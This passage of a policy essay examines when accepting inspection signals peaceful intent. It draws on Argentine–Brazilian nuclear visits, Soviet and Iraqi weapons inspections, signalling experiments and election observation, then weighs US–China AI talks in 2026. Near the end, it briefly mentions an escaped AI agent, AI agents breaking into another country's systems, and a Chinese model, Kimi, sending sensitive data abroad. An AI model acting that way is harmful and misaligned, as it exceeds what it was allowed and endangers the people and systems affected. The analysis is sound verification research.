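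Argentina's new civilian government soon suggested that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* includes an Argentine proposal from May 1985 for mutual safeguards. That autumn the Brazilian press reported that the army minister favoured building a bomb. On 10 October a Brazilian air force plane left its planned route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice. When presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil met in November, Brazil would agree only to a working group.

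Alfonsín then offered, without being asked, to show Sarney the plant at Pilcaniyeu. In July 1987 he took Sarney and about a hundred other Brazilians around it. Two months later Sarney sent an envoy to tell him, before the news became public, that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium too. Sarney showed Alfonsín the Brazilian plant at Aramar in April 1988, and in November they visited Ezeiza, where Argentina was working on extracting plutonium from used fuel. International inspectors had no access to these plants at the time.

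*The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) contains the transcript of a conference at which former officials from Argentina and Brazil recalled their presidents' visits to each other's nuclear plants. The visits were poor technical checks. Roberto Ornstein of Argentina's atomic energy commission said that the presidents and their companions could not easily follow many of the explanations. Technicians from the two countries also visited each other's plants and could generally go where they liked, but their hosts withheld some commercially valuable manufacturing details. None of these visits could have ruled out a second plant elsewhere.

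Brazil had better technical evidence before Sarney's trip. According to Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, then on the staff of Brazil's National Security Council, a diplomat at the embassy in Buenos Aires had studied Pilcaniyeu's energy supply and concluded that the plant didn't have enough power to run the compressors for enrichment on a significant scale.

The hosts gave something up by allowing visits. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, feared that one visit would lead to demands for more. Castro Neves joked that if the two countries were going to see each other naked, he hoped Brazil would look prettier. Sarney had not won an election and depended on the goodwill of the armed forces, which had their own nuclear projects.

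Alfonsín's offer partly met the separating condition. An Argentina that wanted a bomb would have had more to lose by showing Pilcaniyeu, where it would have learned to make the material. By contrast, the hosts in the biological case that follows kept their most important sites closed. A hostile Argentina would also have worried about the demands for access that Nazareth expected to follow in Brazil. But it could have shown visitors a small plant with a peaceful explanation and built a larger one after they left, so Brazil had reason to become only somewhat more confident of its peaceful intent.

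Brazil was already fairly confident that Argentina was peaceful before Argentina offered a visit. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that the two countries were political rivals but never became nuclear rivals. Two generals had signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, after the countries settled a long dispute over a dam. Officials on both sides also resented American limits on nuclear exports, which gave them a common cause. If Brazil thought Argentina was 90% likely to be peaceful, and that a hostile Argentina was half as likely as a peaceful one to offer a visit, the offer would have raised Brazil's estimate to about 95%.

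Brazil's earlier reluctance was weak evidence of its aims. Rubens Ricupero, the envoy who carried the news to Alfonsín in 1987, said that as long as Brazilians thought they were behind in nuclear technology, he and his colleagues struggled to move them toward an agreement. He compared Brazil's enrichment success to tying the game. An Argentine official who took the 1985 refusal as evidence of a secret bomb programme would have misread a decision that came from Brazilian pride and Sarney's weak position.

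In August 1986 the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed deep shafts, apparently meant for a nuclear test, at an air force site in the Serra do Cachimbo. Brazil's government told Argentina informally that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Ornstein recalled that Argentine experts thought the site was unsuitable for waste, but they saw no sign that a test was near, and Argentina did not press the matter.

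At the conference, Castro Neves confirmed that Brazil's air force minister had proposed exploding a nuclear device on 14 March 1985, the day before civilian rule returned. The minister admitted in his own paper that Brazil lacked the means, and João Figueiredo, then president, called the idea madness. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that officers who favoured a bomb never gained much influence. The navy, which argued against weapons, won control of the nuclear programme. Argentina's relaxed response therefore turned out well, but Alfonsín could not have learned what the air force wanted by visiting Aramar as Sarney's guest. Sarney claimed in 2005 that he had ordered the closure of Cachimbo and that the military had disobeyed him, though Castro Neves suspected him of making his own role look better.

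Proper inspections began under new presidents, after Brazil and Argentina had come to trust each other. Fernando Collor of Brazil had one of the Cachimbo shafts sealed in September 1990 and renounced nuclear explosions at the United Nations. That November, he and Carlos Menem of Argentina agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to create a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in which inspectors from each country check the other's plants. An agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, added outside inspectors.

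The earlier visits may have made ABACC easier to accept, but both new presidents had other reasons to want it. They had promised to rescue their economies, and their finance ministries thought suspicion about nuclear programmes was discouraging foreign investment. Ornstein added that Menem's foreign ministers were eager to please Washington.

Mallea and colleagues warn that the former officials had a motive to make the story sound smooth, because both countries use their good record to resist more intrusive international inspection. Diplomatic cables from the time show more friction than the officials remembered. This is a reason to give less weight to their accounts of personal warmth between Alfonsín and Sarney, but not to the dates of the offers and refusals, which come from documents.

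### Biological laboratories in the Soviet Union and Russia

While Americans were watching the gates of the missile plant at Votkinsk, the Soviet Union was running a large biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had helped to draft. It sincerely gave up its medium-range missiles but deceived the same rivals about its work on anthrax and plague. An observer who took its openness about missiles as evidence about its weapons in general would have been seriously mistaken.

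Western intelligence agencies had suspected the programme for years. Late in 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described it in detail. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes what happened next. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits that followed, so he knew the process from the inside and also had a stake in how people judged it.

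Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev, and in 1990 he invited them to see the laboratories. The three governments then spent months negotiating how many visitors could come, how long they could stay and which vaccinations they needed. The Soviets used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

In January 1991 a British and American team visited four institutes belonging to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian medical enterprise. At Obolensk their hosts kept them out of some of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad the hosts said a milling machine was for grinding salt.

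The Soviet government let the visitors in, despite having so much to hide, because it had much to lose by refusing. Britain and the United States already had Pasechnik's account, and Gorbachev needed their goodwill. He also had less to fear from discovery than one might expect. Kelly writes that the political turmoil of the time moderated the pressure that London and Washington could apply, and that in later years they had to weigh the matter against their other business with Moscow.

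With the payoffs in the model of A and B, a hostile state accepts inspection if its expected loss from detection is below 10. If it would lose only 12 from exposure, it accepts even an 80% chance of being exposed, because its expected loss is 9.6. Gorbachev's invitation was therefore weak evidence that he had nothing to hide, and the team was right to arrive suspicious.

Inspectors learned more from what they saw than from their hosts' obstruction, which would have misled them on its own. The American drug company Pfizer was not making weapons, but it was so worried about its trade secrets that it would not let Russian visitors into two of its sites in 1994 until Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Inspectors at the Soviet institutes could compare the evasions with what a defector had told them, and they found test chambers and other equipment that their hosts could not credibly explain. Kelly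 considers the defector's information crucial because it gave the inspectors a baseline for judging what their hosts told them.

A Soviet team made a return visit to four American sites in December 1991. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas they saw the derelict remains of the weapons programme that the United States had ended in 1969. One member of the team, the Biopreparat deputy director Kantajan Alibekov, later defected and wrote that the trip had convinced him there was no American programme. Moscow still claimed that the Americans had merely mothballed their programme, because the claim was useful.

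Concealment continued after the leadership in Moscow changed, despite a confession and a better agreement. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, under which Russia would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Yeltsin also ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. The Russian academics on the inquiry watched British and American observers ask the questions, then concluded that nothing improper was going on.

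On further visits in 1993 and 1994, visitors found large production lines in hardened buildings, and space for machines to fill weapons. Russia never opened its military laboratories, which Kelly thought were the core of the programme. Many of the directors who had run the illegal work kept their jobs. The process ended in 1996, when Washington did not answer a letter from the Russian foreign minister.

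The British and American governments reached a correct conclusion about the past, which Yeltsin's admission confirmed, but they did not find out whether the programme had ended. Inspecting Biopreparat could not settle that, because it was peripheral to the programme. Even if Russia had stopped, it would have needed to open the military sites to prove it.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

Kelly also inspected Iraq, and he compared the two countries in the same 2002 chapter. Both had denied everything until a defector exposed them, then made partial admissions. He thought it "remotely possible" that both had ended their programmes, as Iraq in fact had.

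Inspectors had reason to distrust a clean result in Iraq. Baker recounts that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while international inspectors were visiting. They concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared, and the secret work was elsewhere.

In April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under supervision, and said economic sanctions would stay until it complied. Saddam's government agreed because it had lost the Gulf War and wanted the sanctions lifted. A government that meant to keep its weapons would have agreed too, so observers could not tell from his consent whether he meant to disarm. They might have learned more from Alfonsín's offer, because it was unprompted.

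Iraq then complied by destroying its weapons that summer, but it did so in secret, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's notice for a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Because no inspectors had watched, Iraq later struggled to show that the weapons were gone. In a talk published by the University of Oxford (2023), she said that inspectors and the main Security Council members had concluded by late 1991 that Iraq's method was to "cheat and retreat". She thought hardly anything Iraq did after that could have changed their minds.

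Even honest disclosures hurt Iraq's credibility. An article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1996) discussed new Iraqi admissions, which might have been meant to pre-empt what recent defectors were about to say. According to the article, Iraq had at first seemed to show the inspectors everything it had hidden, but then other programmes surfaced. The article expressed doubt that inspectors had found all the sites and weapons. That doubt was sensible because each admission, though it left Iraq with one less secret, also proved that its previous declaration had been false.

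In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) writes that if Saddam revealed more, the sanctions would probably stay because Iraq had lied, and if he denied having more to reveal, they would stay because nobody believed him. He also had trouble controlling his officials, who kept behaving as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, puts more of the blame on Washington. He argues that the main obstacle to full openness was Iraq's doubt that the sanctions would ever end, because the United States could not credibly promise to stop punishing it. A state that expects punishment whatever the inspectors find gains nothing by admitting them, so it has no reason to accept any leakage. Saddam expected the leakage to be severe because he feared that inspectors were helping to plan a coup.

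Observers could explain the obstruction that followed in at least two ways. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, read the disputes of 1997 and 1998 as a deliberate campaign in which Saddam picked fights over matters too small to justify force and won compromises that made the inspections less and less effective. Coe and Vaynman's evidence that most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's personal security suggests that the motive was to protect him. Under either explanation, Iraq would have kept inspectors out of a palace, so observers could not tell from the obstruction alone which was right.

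The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, when an American invasion already seemed likely. Braut-Hegghammer argued in her talk *Cheaters Dilemma* that by then any new admission would have strengthened the case for war. Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages. The inspectors made more than 700 visits in less than four months and found no stocks of banned weapons.

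Bayes' rule shows why this did so little to reassure a convinced sceptic. Suppose an American official was 95% sure that Iraq had weapons and thought inspectors had a 20% chance of finding them in any month. After one clean month he should still have been about 94% sure, and after four months about 89%. It would have taken 14 clean months to bring him below 50%. This assumes that the chance of finding weapons each month was independent of earlier searches. An official who believed that Iraq had one excellent hiding place would have learned less.

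He might also have favoured war even if he had been much less confident. A post on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, argues that the main American motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which Washington expected to shift power quickly in Iraq's favour. Patell and Guest calculate that a risk of little more than 10% can be enough for a state to attack. Four months of clean inspections would have left this official's estimate of the risk far above that level.

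Historians disagree about whether fear of weapons drove the decision to invade Iraq. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a security school, which emphasises that fear, and a hegemony school, which says that the United States invaded to preserve and extend its dominance. If the hegemony school is right, the decision did not depend on what the inspectors found, and Iraq was a poor test of whether inspections can reassure a rival.

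Saddam led Iraq throughout, so a change of leader there can't explain why American policy hardened. The bigger changes were in the United States, where a new president took office in 2001 and the attacks of 11 September made officials much less willing to accept a small risk. France, Germany and Russia received the same inspection reports in early 2003 and wanted the inspections to continue. The United States invaded in March, and its search teams then spent more than a year looking for stockpiles that did not exist.

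## Do outsiders draw the right conclusion from accepted scrutiny?

In early 2003 the French and American governments read the same reports from the inspectors in Iraq and drew opposite conclusions. Rivals can misread even a signal that ought to inform them. Individual cases can't show how often this happens, because governments send such signals alongside speeches, troop movements and other actions, and historians struggle to tell which of them changed a rival's mind. Some researchers have therefore run experiments that vary one thing at a time, and others have studied forms of scrutiny that dozens of governments have accepted, such as foreign election observers.

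### Senders and receivers in the laboratory

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments on sunk costs. Quek randomly gave some participants more reason than others to stand firm in a dispute, and let them give something up to show their resolve. Those with more reason to stand firm made this sacrifice more often, as signaling theory predicts. But the receivers did not back down as the senders expected, which Quek calls a sender-receiver gap.

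If the same gap exists in reassurance, A's government will expect more credit for admitting inspectors than B gives it. A's leaders know how hard they argued over the decision and which secrets they put at risk, but B sees only the invitation. But Quek's participants were trying to look tough, and people may judge a peaceful gesture differently. In his later paper on the four kinds of cost, Quek observes that policymakers rarely mention the logic of sunk costs even when they send costly signals, so they may not think of it when they receive one either.

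Yoder and Haynes tested reassurance by having people play Kydd's two-round game for money. Their 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, played it between 24 and 43 times in each of 18 sessions, producing 8,046 observations. The experimenters gave each player a cooperative or a hostile type and told them the probability that their partner was cooperative (a third, a half or two thirds). The stakes in the trial round ranged from a fifth to double those in the main round. In the main round, a cooperative player earned $1 if both sides cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a partner who cooperated, 33 cents if both competed, and nothing if exploited. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if correct, and said how sure they were.

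The players mostly read the signals in the right direction. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves in the trial round came from cooperative types, so such a move was weak evidence of good intent. At the highest stakes, nearly 85% did. Players' trust in their partners also rose more after a cooperative move when the stakes were higher.

Yet many cooperative pairs still ended up in conflict. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a cooperative partner, 60 to 80% of cooperative pairs failed to cooperate in the main round, even at medium stakes. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, so their model predicted that every cooperative pair would cooperate under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes.

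They regard this as an easy first test of the theory, since the players knew the payoffs and the odds exactly. Governments know neither, and a mistake could lead to war rather than the loss of a dollar. But the players couldn't talk to each other, while governments can negotiate for years and have experts study every move. The experiment therefore can't show how often two peaceful nuclear powers would fail to recognise each other. It does suggest that the low trust between them will be a bigger obstacle than Kydd's model implies.

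People can also trust a costly signal too much. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) varied how much effort it took to send a promise. Recipients trusted the sender more often when the promise had taken more effort, although those senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not say they expected these promises to be more reliable, so something other than a considered belief seems to have affected their choices.

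Inspections could easily mislead the country that carries them out. If country B inspects country A's AI training and testing, B's officials may trust A more because it approved hundreds of visits and pulled its best engineers off other work, even if a hostile A would have done the same.

### Observers who have already made up their minds

Two people can see the same costly signal and disagree about what it means. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) used two survey experiments to study how the American public judged the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Iran accepted international inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who became more trusting in response to costly signals tended to be those who needed reassurance least, so the signals widened differences of opinion that they should have narrowed.

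A's acceptance of inspectors can widen disagreement within B's government. Suppose a dove there thinks there is a 60% chance that A is cooperative, and that a hostile A would be half as likely as a cooperative one to accept inspectors. When A accepts, the dove's estimate should rise to 75%. A hawk starts at 20% and thinks a hostile A would be just as likely to accept, so the hawk's estimate stays at 20%. The gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 55. Both have updated correctly given their assumptions about a hostile A, and A's acceptance doesn't settle whose assumption is right.

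Kertzer and colleagues describe how people tend to accept information that fits their wider beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't. After learning that A accepted the checks, a hawk may decide for the first time that a hostile A would have accepted them too. B's officials can guard against this by writing down, before they request the checks, how likely they think each type of state is to agree.

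Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found that people also judge aggressive and friendly acts by different standards. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents saw credible evidence of hostility when another country mobilised a small part of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory when the country removed even a large part. If B's officials judge inspections in this way, A could admit inspectors for years with little effect on B's opinion of it, then badly damage that opinion by turning one team away.

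Kim and Kertzer and colleagues surveyed ordinary citizens, who don't decide whether to attack a rival. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, defend public samples partly by citing earlier research on resolve, in which most findings from the American public also held for members of Israel's parliament. But they also cite Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. So expertise may not protect B's leaders from the errors seen in surveys.

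### Do voters punish a broken promise of peace?

A public promise to keep admitting B's inspectors constrains A only if breaking it would hurt A's leader. Political scientists use the term *audience cost* for the harm a leader suffers at home for breaking their word to a foreign state. They have good evidence that voters punish leaders who make a threat and then back down, but they disagree about whether voters punish leaders who break a promise not to use force.

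*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) compares how people react when a president abandons a threat to intervene in a conflict and when a president breaks a promise to stay out. In the experiment, 2,226 people read about one country invading its neighbour. Some read that the American president had threatened to intervene, others that the president had promised to stay out. The president then either kept to this position or reversed it, and some respondents also read that new information had prompted the reversal. The president lost support for either reversal, but more for abandoning the threat. New information softened the reaction in both cases, but less so when the president had promised to stay out.

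Takei and Philip Paolino repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and reported the results in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022). Respondents again punished a president who abandoned a threat, but they supported a president who went to war after promising to stay out no less than one who acted consistently. Takei and Paolino suggest that the earlier result may have depended on the time or the context.

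Yoder cites this failed replication as a reason to doubt that leaders can use audience costs to reassure a rival. He adds that the experiments simulate an acute crisis, while reassuring a rival takes many years, often across several governments. He also expects voters to be hawkish. They may see little wrong with withdrawing a concession to an adversary, and could view barring B's inspectors as such a withdrawal.

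The scenario also differs from an AI inspection in the president's reason for breaking the promise, which probably matters. The president in the experiment promised to stay out but then intervened against an invader, which many people would find admirable. A president who expelled B's inspectors to dominate B would have a worse excuse, but might offer voters a larger reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the excuse or the reward would matter more to them.

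Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) objects to the standard survey design. People dislike inconsistent politicians on any subject, so their disapproval of an inconsistent president in a survey doesn't show that they care about the country's reputation abroad. The leader would still lose support if voters noticed the inconsistency, whatever their reason for minding it. But real voters have to notice it for themselves among all the other news, so the surveys may exaggerate how much support a leader would lose.

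Patell and Guest take a more hopeful view of the evidence, although they too doubt that American voters would punish a promise broken to an adversary. They cite a survey experiment as showing that audience costs can make assurances credible, but the experiment instead measured how a country's behaviour affects its reputation among foreigners. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future military build-up by either China or Japan. Some also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This information reduced the share of respondents who thought they would be likely to believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. The fall for Japan was 5 points and not statistically significant.

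The Americans therefore judged a rival's broken promise more harshly than an ally's. But the experiment didn't measure whether Chinese or Japanese citizens would punish their own leaders, so it doesn't contradict the failed replication, which concerned a leader's own voters. It also didn't test whether the prospect of a damaged reputation makes a state's promise more believable at the outset, and the broken promises had no significant effect on respondents' willingness to work with either government. A state that breaks its word about inspections would probably lose some credibility abroad, but B can't count on A's public to enforce the promise.

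For a promise to reassure B, B also has to recognise that A's leader would be punished for breaking it. Takei and colleagues studied a similar question about threats. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign country in a dispute with the United States over a military base. When its leader made a threat and then did nothing, the share of respondents who expected the country's own people to approve was 28.6 percentage points lower than when the leader had made no threat. The drop was similar for democracies (27.1 points) and dictatorships (30.0 points).

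This result is more encouraging than Quek's. Takei and colleagues suggest that receivers may understand tied hands better than sunk costs. If so, and if A could find a real penalty for expelling B's inspectors, B would probably understand it.

### When almost everyone accepts scrutiny

The history of foreign election observation offers evidence about how the meaning of accepting scrutiny changes as more governments accept it. A government that invites foreign observers lets them watch its polling stations and publish what they see. Sovereign states almost never invited observers before the 1960s, but by 2006 observers attended about four in five national elections.

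Susan Hyde, a political scientist, explained why inviting election observers became common in *Catch Us If You Can* (2011), and tested her explanation with data on elections around the world from 1960 to 2006. The first governments to invite observers wanted to show that they were serious about democracy. As aid, trade and prestige came to depend more on being democratic, other sincere governments copied them. Foreign governments then began to assume that any honest government would invite observers, so refusing looked like an admission of fraud. Leaders who planned to cheat started inviting observers too, and accepted the risk of a bad report.

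Some leaders who accepted election observers were then publicly accused of fraud by them. Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, let observers watch the May 1989 election, and former US president Jimmy Carter, who led one of the teams, publicly denounced the fraud.

Observers can also make cheating harder. In *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (2007), Hyde studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which observers received lists of polling stations drawn up in a way that resembled random assignment. The incumbent's share of the first-round vote was about six percentage points lower at the stations they visited. The visits therefore hurt a government that benefited from fraud, but such governments still invited observers.

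The same could happen to AI inspections if they became common. The rates in this table are invented, and B initially believes there is a 50% chance that any given state is cooperative.

| How common acceptance is | Cooperative states that accept | Hostile states that accept | B's belief after acceptance | B's belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 30% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Spreading | 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
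| Normal | 98% | 90% | 0.52 | 0.17 |

As acceptance spreads, it becomes weaker evidence of good intent, while refusal becomes stronger evidence of hostility because fewer cooperative states still refuse.

In the model of A and B, this happens because refusing becomes worse for A. A hostile A facing a 30% chance of detection refused because accepting would have left it 2 worse off. If refusal now brings suspicion that leaves it 5 worse off, it does better to accept. A cooperative A that used to refuse because leakage would have left it 2 worse off will now accept too, even if it still worries about its secrets.

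When accepting inspection becomes normal, more hostile states accept it, so the inspectors' findings become more useful. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of noticing a hidden project. A visit that finds nothing raises B's belief that the host is peaceful from 0.86 to about 0.90 when acceptance is rare, and from 0.52 to about 0.61 when it is normal. Hostile hosts therefore have more reason to influence who inspects them, because a government that can choose its inspectors can follow the norm at much less risk. After several elections in former Soviet states, observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a regional body in which Russia is the leading member, praised votes that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had criticised.

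An observer who deeply distrusts A may give little weight to either its consent or its refusal. Suppose an official in B thinks there is only a 5% chance that A is cooperative. Once accepting checks is normal, A's consent raises this to about 5.4%, and refusal lowers it to about 1%. The official will favour the same policy either way. Earlier, when acceptance was rare, consent would have raised the estimate to 24%, provided the official believed that few hostile states would agree. A's offer may therefore be most informative if A makes it before anyone expects one.

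Election observation differs from AI inspection in ways that limit this comparison. Most of the governments Hyde studied needed aid or recognition from richer democracies, which could withhold it if they refused observers. Nobody has that much leverage over the United States or China. Scores of states hold elections, so outsiders can learn how often honest and dishonest governments invite observers, but very few states have leading AI laboratories. If two of them accepted inspectors, B would still have no reliable way to estimate the rates in the table.

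Election observers also usually come from international organisations or private groups, and what they learn in a polling station won't help anyone win a war. Inspectors from a nuclear-armed rival might learn something that would help the rival win one. A peaceful great power could therefore keep refusing inspections long after smaller states had made accepting them normal, and B shouldn't judge that refusal as it would a smaller state's.

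### Accepting scrutiny to look dangerous

B may also be wrong about what A was trying to signal. The 1984 United Nations Convention Against Torture requires its members to prosecute suspected torturers found on their territory or extradite them to a country that will. Many dictatorships that torture their opponents have signed it, even though they would seem to have good reason to stay out.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, argue that some authoritarian regimes sign the convention to frighten their opponents. A leader who signs and continues to torture is more likely to be prosecuted if he loses power, so he has more reason to hold on to office by any means. His opponents understand this, take his signature as a credible sign that he will use whatever force he needs, and are less inclined to challenge him.

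Hollyer and Rosendorff set this argument out in a formal model, in which governments that torture heavily are more likely to sign than those that torture less. The model also implies that leaders who sign stay in power longer and face less domestic opposition. When they compared authoritarian governments that had signed with those that had not, they found support for both predictions.

Because governments choose whether to sign, these comparisons can't rule out other explanations. Dictators who already felt secure might have been more willing to take the risk, so their security would explain the signature rather than the reverse. James Vreeland argues in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008) that dictatorships with several political parties tend to torture more because they face more open opposition, and that the same parties press them for concessions such as joining the convention.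 On this account, the signature shows that a leader is under pressure at home.

The comparison with AI is loose, because a government can sign the convention without letting anyone into its prisons. But A might likewise accept inspectors to impress someone other than B, or to show B something other than peaceful intent. It might want to reassure an ally or the country that supplies its chips. Or it might want B's inspectors to see an enormous computing centre and report that A is too far ahead to challenge. B could then learn how strong A is without learning what A plans to do with that strength.

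## Which AI offers made so far are costly signals, and which are cheap talk?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to alert each other to serious incidents. American AI companies had also promised to let outsiders examine their work. But neither government appears to have opened a laboratory to the other's inspectors, so each has to judge the other by smaller offers, many of which a hostile government could have made just as easily.

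CSET tried to sort such offers in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*, which applies Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. Besides test facilities and chip tracking, its examples include votes in international bodies (tied hands), licensing rules for algorithms (sunk costs) and investment in interpretable models (reducible costs).

Most of these offers would burden a hostile state no more than a cooperative one. A government that planned to use AI against a rival would still want to understand its own models, and it might still require licenses for algorithms to control its companies.

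CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that a signal can be costly even when a government doesn't intend it to be. When American officials promote "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects rights and privacy, they may alienate partners who don't share those principles and invite charges of hypocrisy. Companies may weigh costs differently from governments, and their interests may conflict with those of their home state. A state that sends several signals at once can also contradict itself. The summary recommends that officials include costly signals in tabletop exercises, or simulated crises, with allies and competitors.

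Four questions help to separate the costly offers from the cheap ones:

- Who chose to make the offer, and could they have refused?
- What does it expose?
- Would a hostile actor lose more by accepting it than a cooperative one, which is the condition for the two types to separate?
- What happens to an actor that breaks its word, and would anyone notice?

### The incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" was very important, according to The Tribune's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, the White House announced a regular dialogue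 and a communication channel for incidents (fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

Both governments agreed to this freely, but doing so exposed almost nothing. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. If one government hid an incident and the other found out, the first could therefore say that the incident didn't qualify.

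A hostile government might even want a hotline more than a peaceful government would. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline could help if AI agents broke into sensitive systems in the other country, because it is unclear how either government would otherwise show that it had not ordered an attack. That is a good reason to have a hotline, but a government that had ordered the attack could also use it to call the attack an accident.

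Using the channel could reveal more than agreeing to it. If A told B about an escaped AI agent that B had not detected, A would embarrass itself and disclose a weakness. B would learn that A is willing to admit accidents, but a hostile A could do the same while hiding its attacks.

Some Chinese commentators want firmer duties. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, used its preview of the November talks to call for agreement on which events governments must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. It also called for the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk. Under such rules, a government would have something to lose by staying silent, but only if its rival found out.

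Observers in each country can explain the other's interest in talks without assuming peaceful intent. Asia Times (2026) described Chinese state media and commentators who thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom the Straits Times also quotes, thinks instead that Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. These explanations contradict each other, but under either one, Washington could have wanted the talks whatever its long-term aims.

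Bessent explained China's interest by telling Axios that Beijing had not realised how powerful its open-source models were (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He pointed to an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. If he is right, China's interest in preventing accidents is probably sincere, but a state can fear accidents and still plan to use AI against its rival.

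China may also hope for something in return. According to a commentary from Fudan University, trade negotiators are coordinating the AI talks, which are likely to lean towards trade and export controls. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip controls out of his September proposal. Beijing's later agreement was slightly more informative as a result, because the US had not promised it chips in exchange.

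*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Two governments that distrust each other completely could still benefit from that habit, so the case for the channel does not depend on what it reveals about intentions.

### Has either government offered access?

Neither government appears to have offered the other access to AI training or testing by 4 December 2026. The closest idea, which was circulating before the September summit, was "previewing new AI models between the two countries". The Tribune's *Super Intelligence will be a big topic* mentions it among several ideas that the governments had not agreed on. On the day of the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

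Previewing would probably mean letting one government try the other's model before release. The testers would learn what the model can do, and might copy some of its abilities by training their own model on its answers. But they wouldn't need to enter a computing centre or talk to its engineers, so they would have almost no chance of finding a hidden project. A hostile host would risk about as much as a peaceful one, so if Washington and Beijing had agreed to previews, each would have learned more about the other's technology than about its plans.

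On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Explaining how one tests models is very different from a procedural check, in which a rival watches the tests. American officials could describe how they look for dangerous biological knowledge without showing the Chinese a single model, and the Chinese could not tell whether any American laboratory followed the description. A hostile government would gladly join such an exchange, since it too wants reliable models and would like to know what the other side's testers look for.

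Neither government has good access to its own laboratories. Bessent told Axios that the American government's reviews of new models are voluntary, although it reserves the right to intervene if a company proceeds despite safety concerns. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"), point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million.

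China's government has more power over its companies, and its internet regulator has recently required security testing and ways of tracing models. But Lee and Hedlin find that several agencies share supervision and that some lack technical skill. Many of the most experienced specialists work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's best models, let alone its internal logs.

A government that has never seen a laboratory's training logs can't readily offer them to a rival, so the lack of such an offer is poor evidence that either country is hiding a hostile project.

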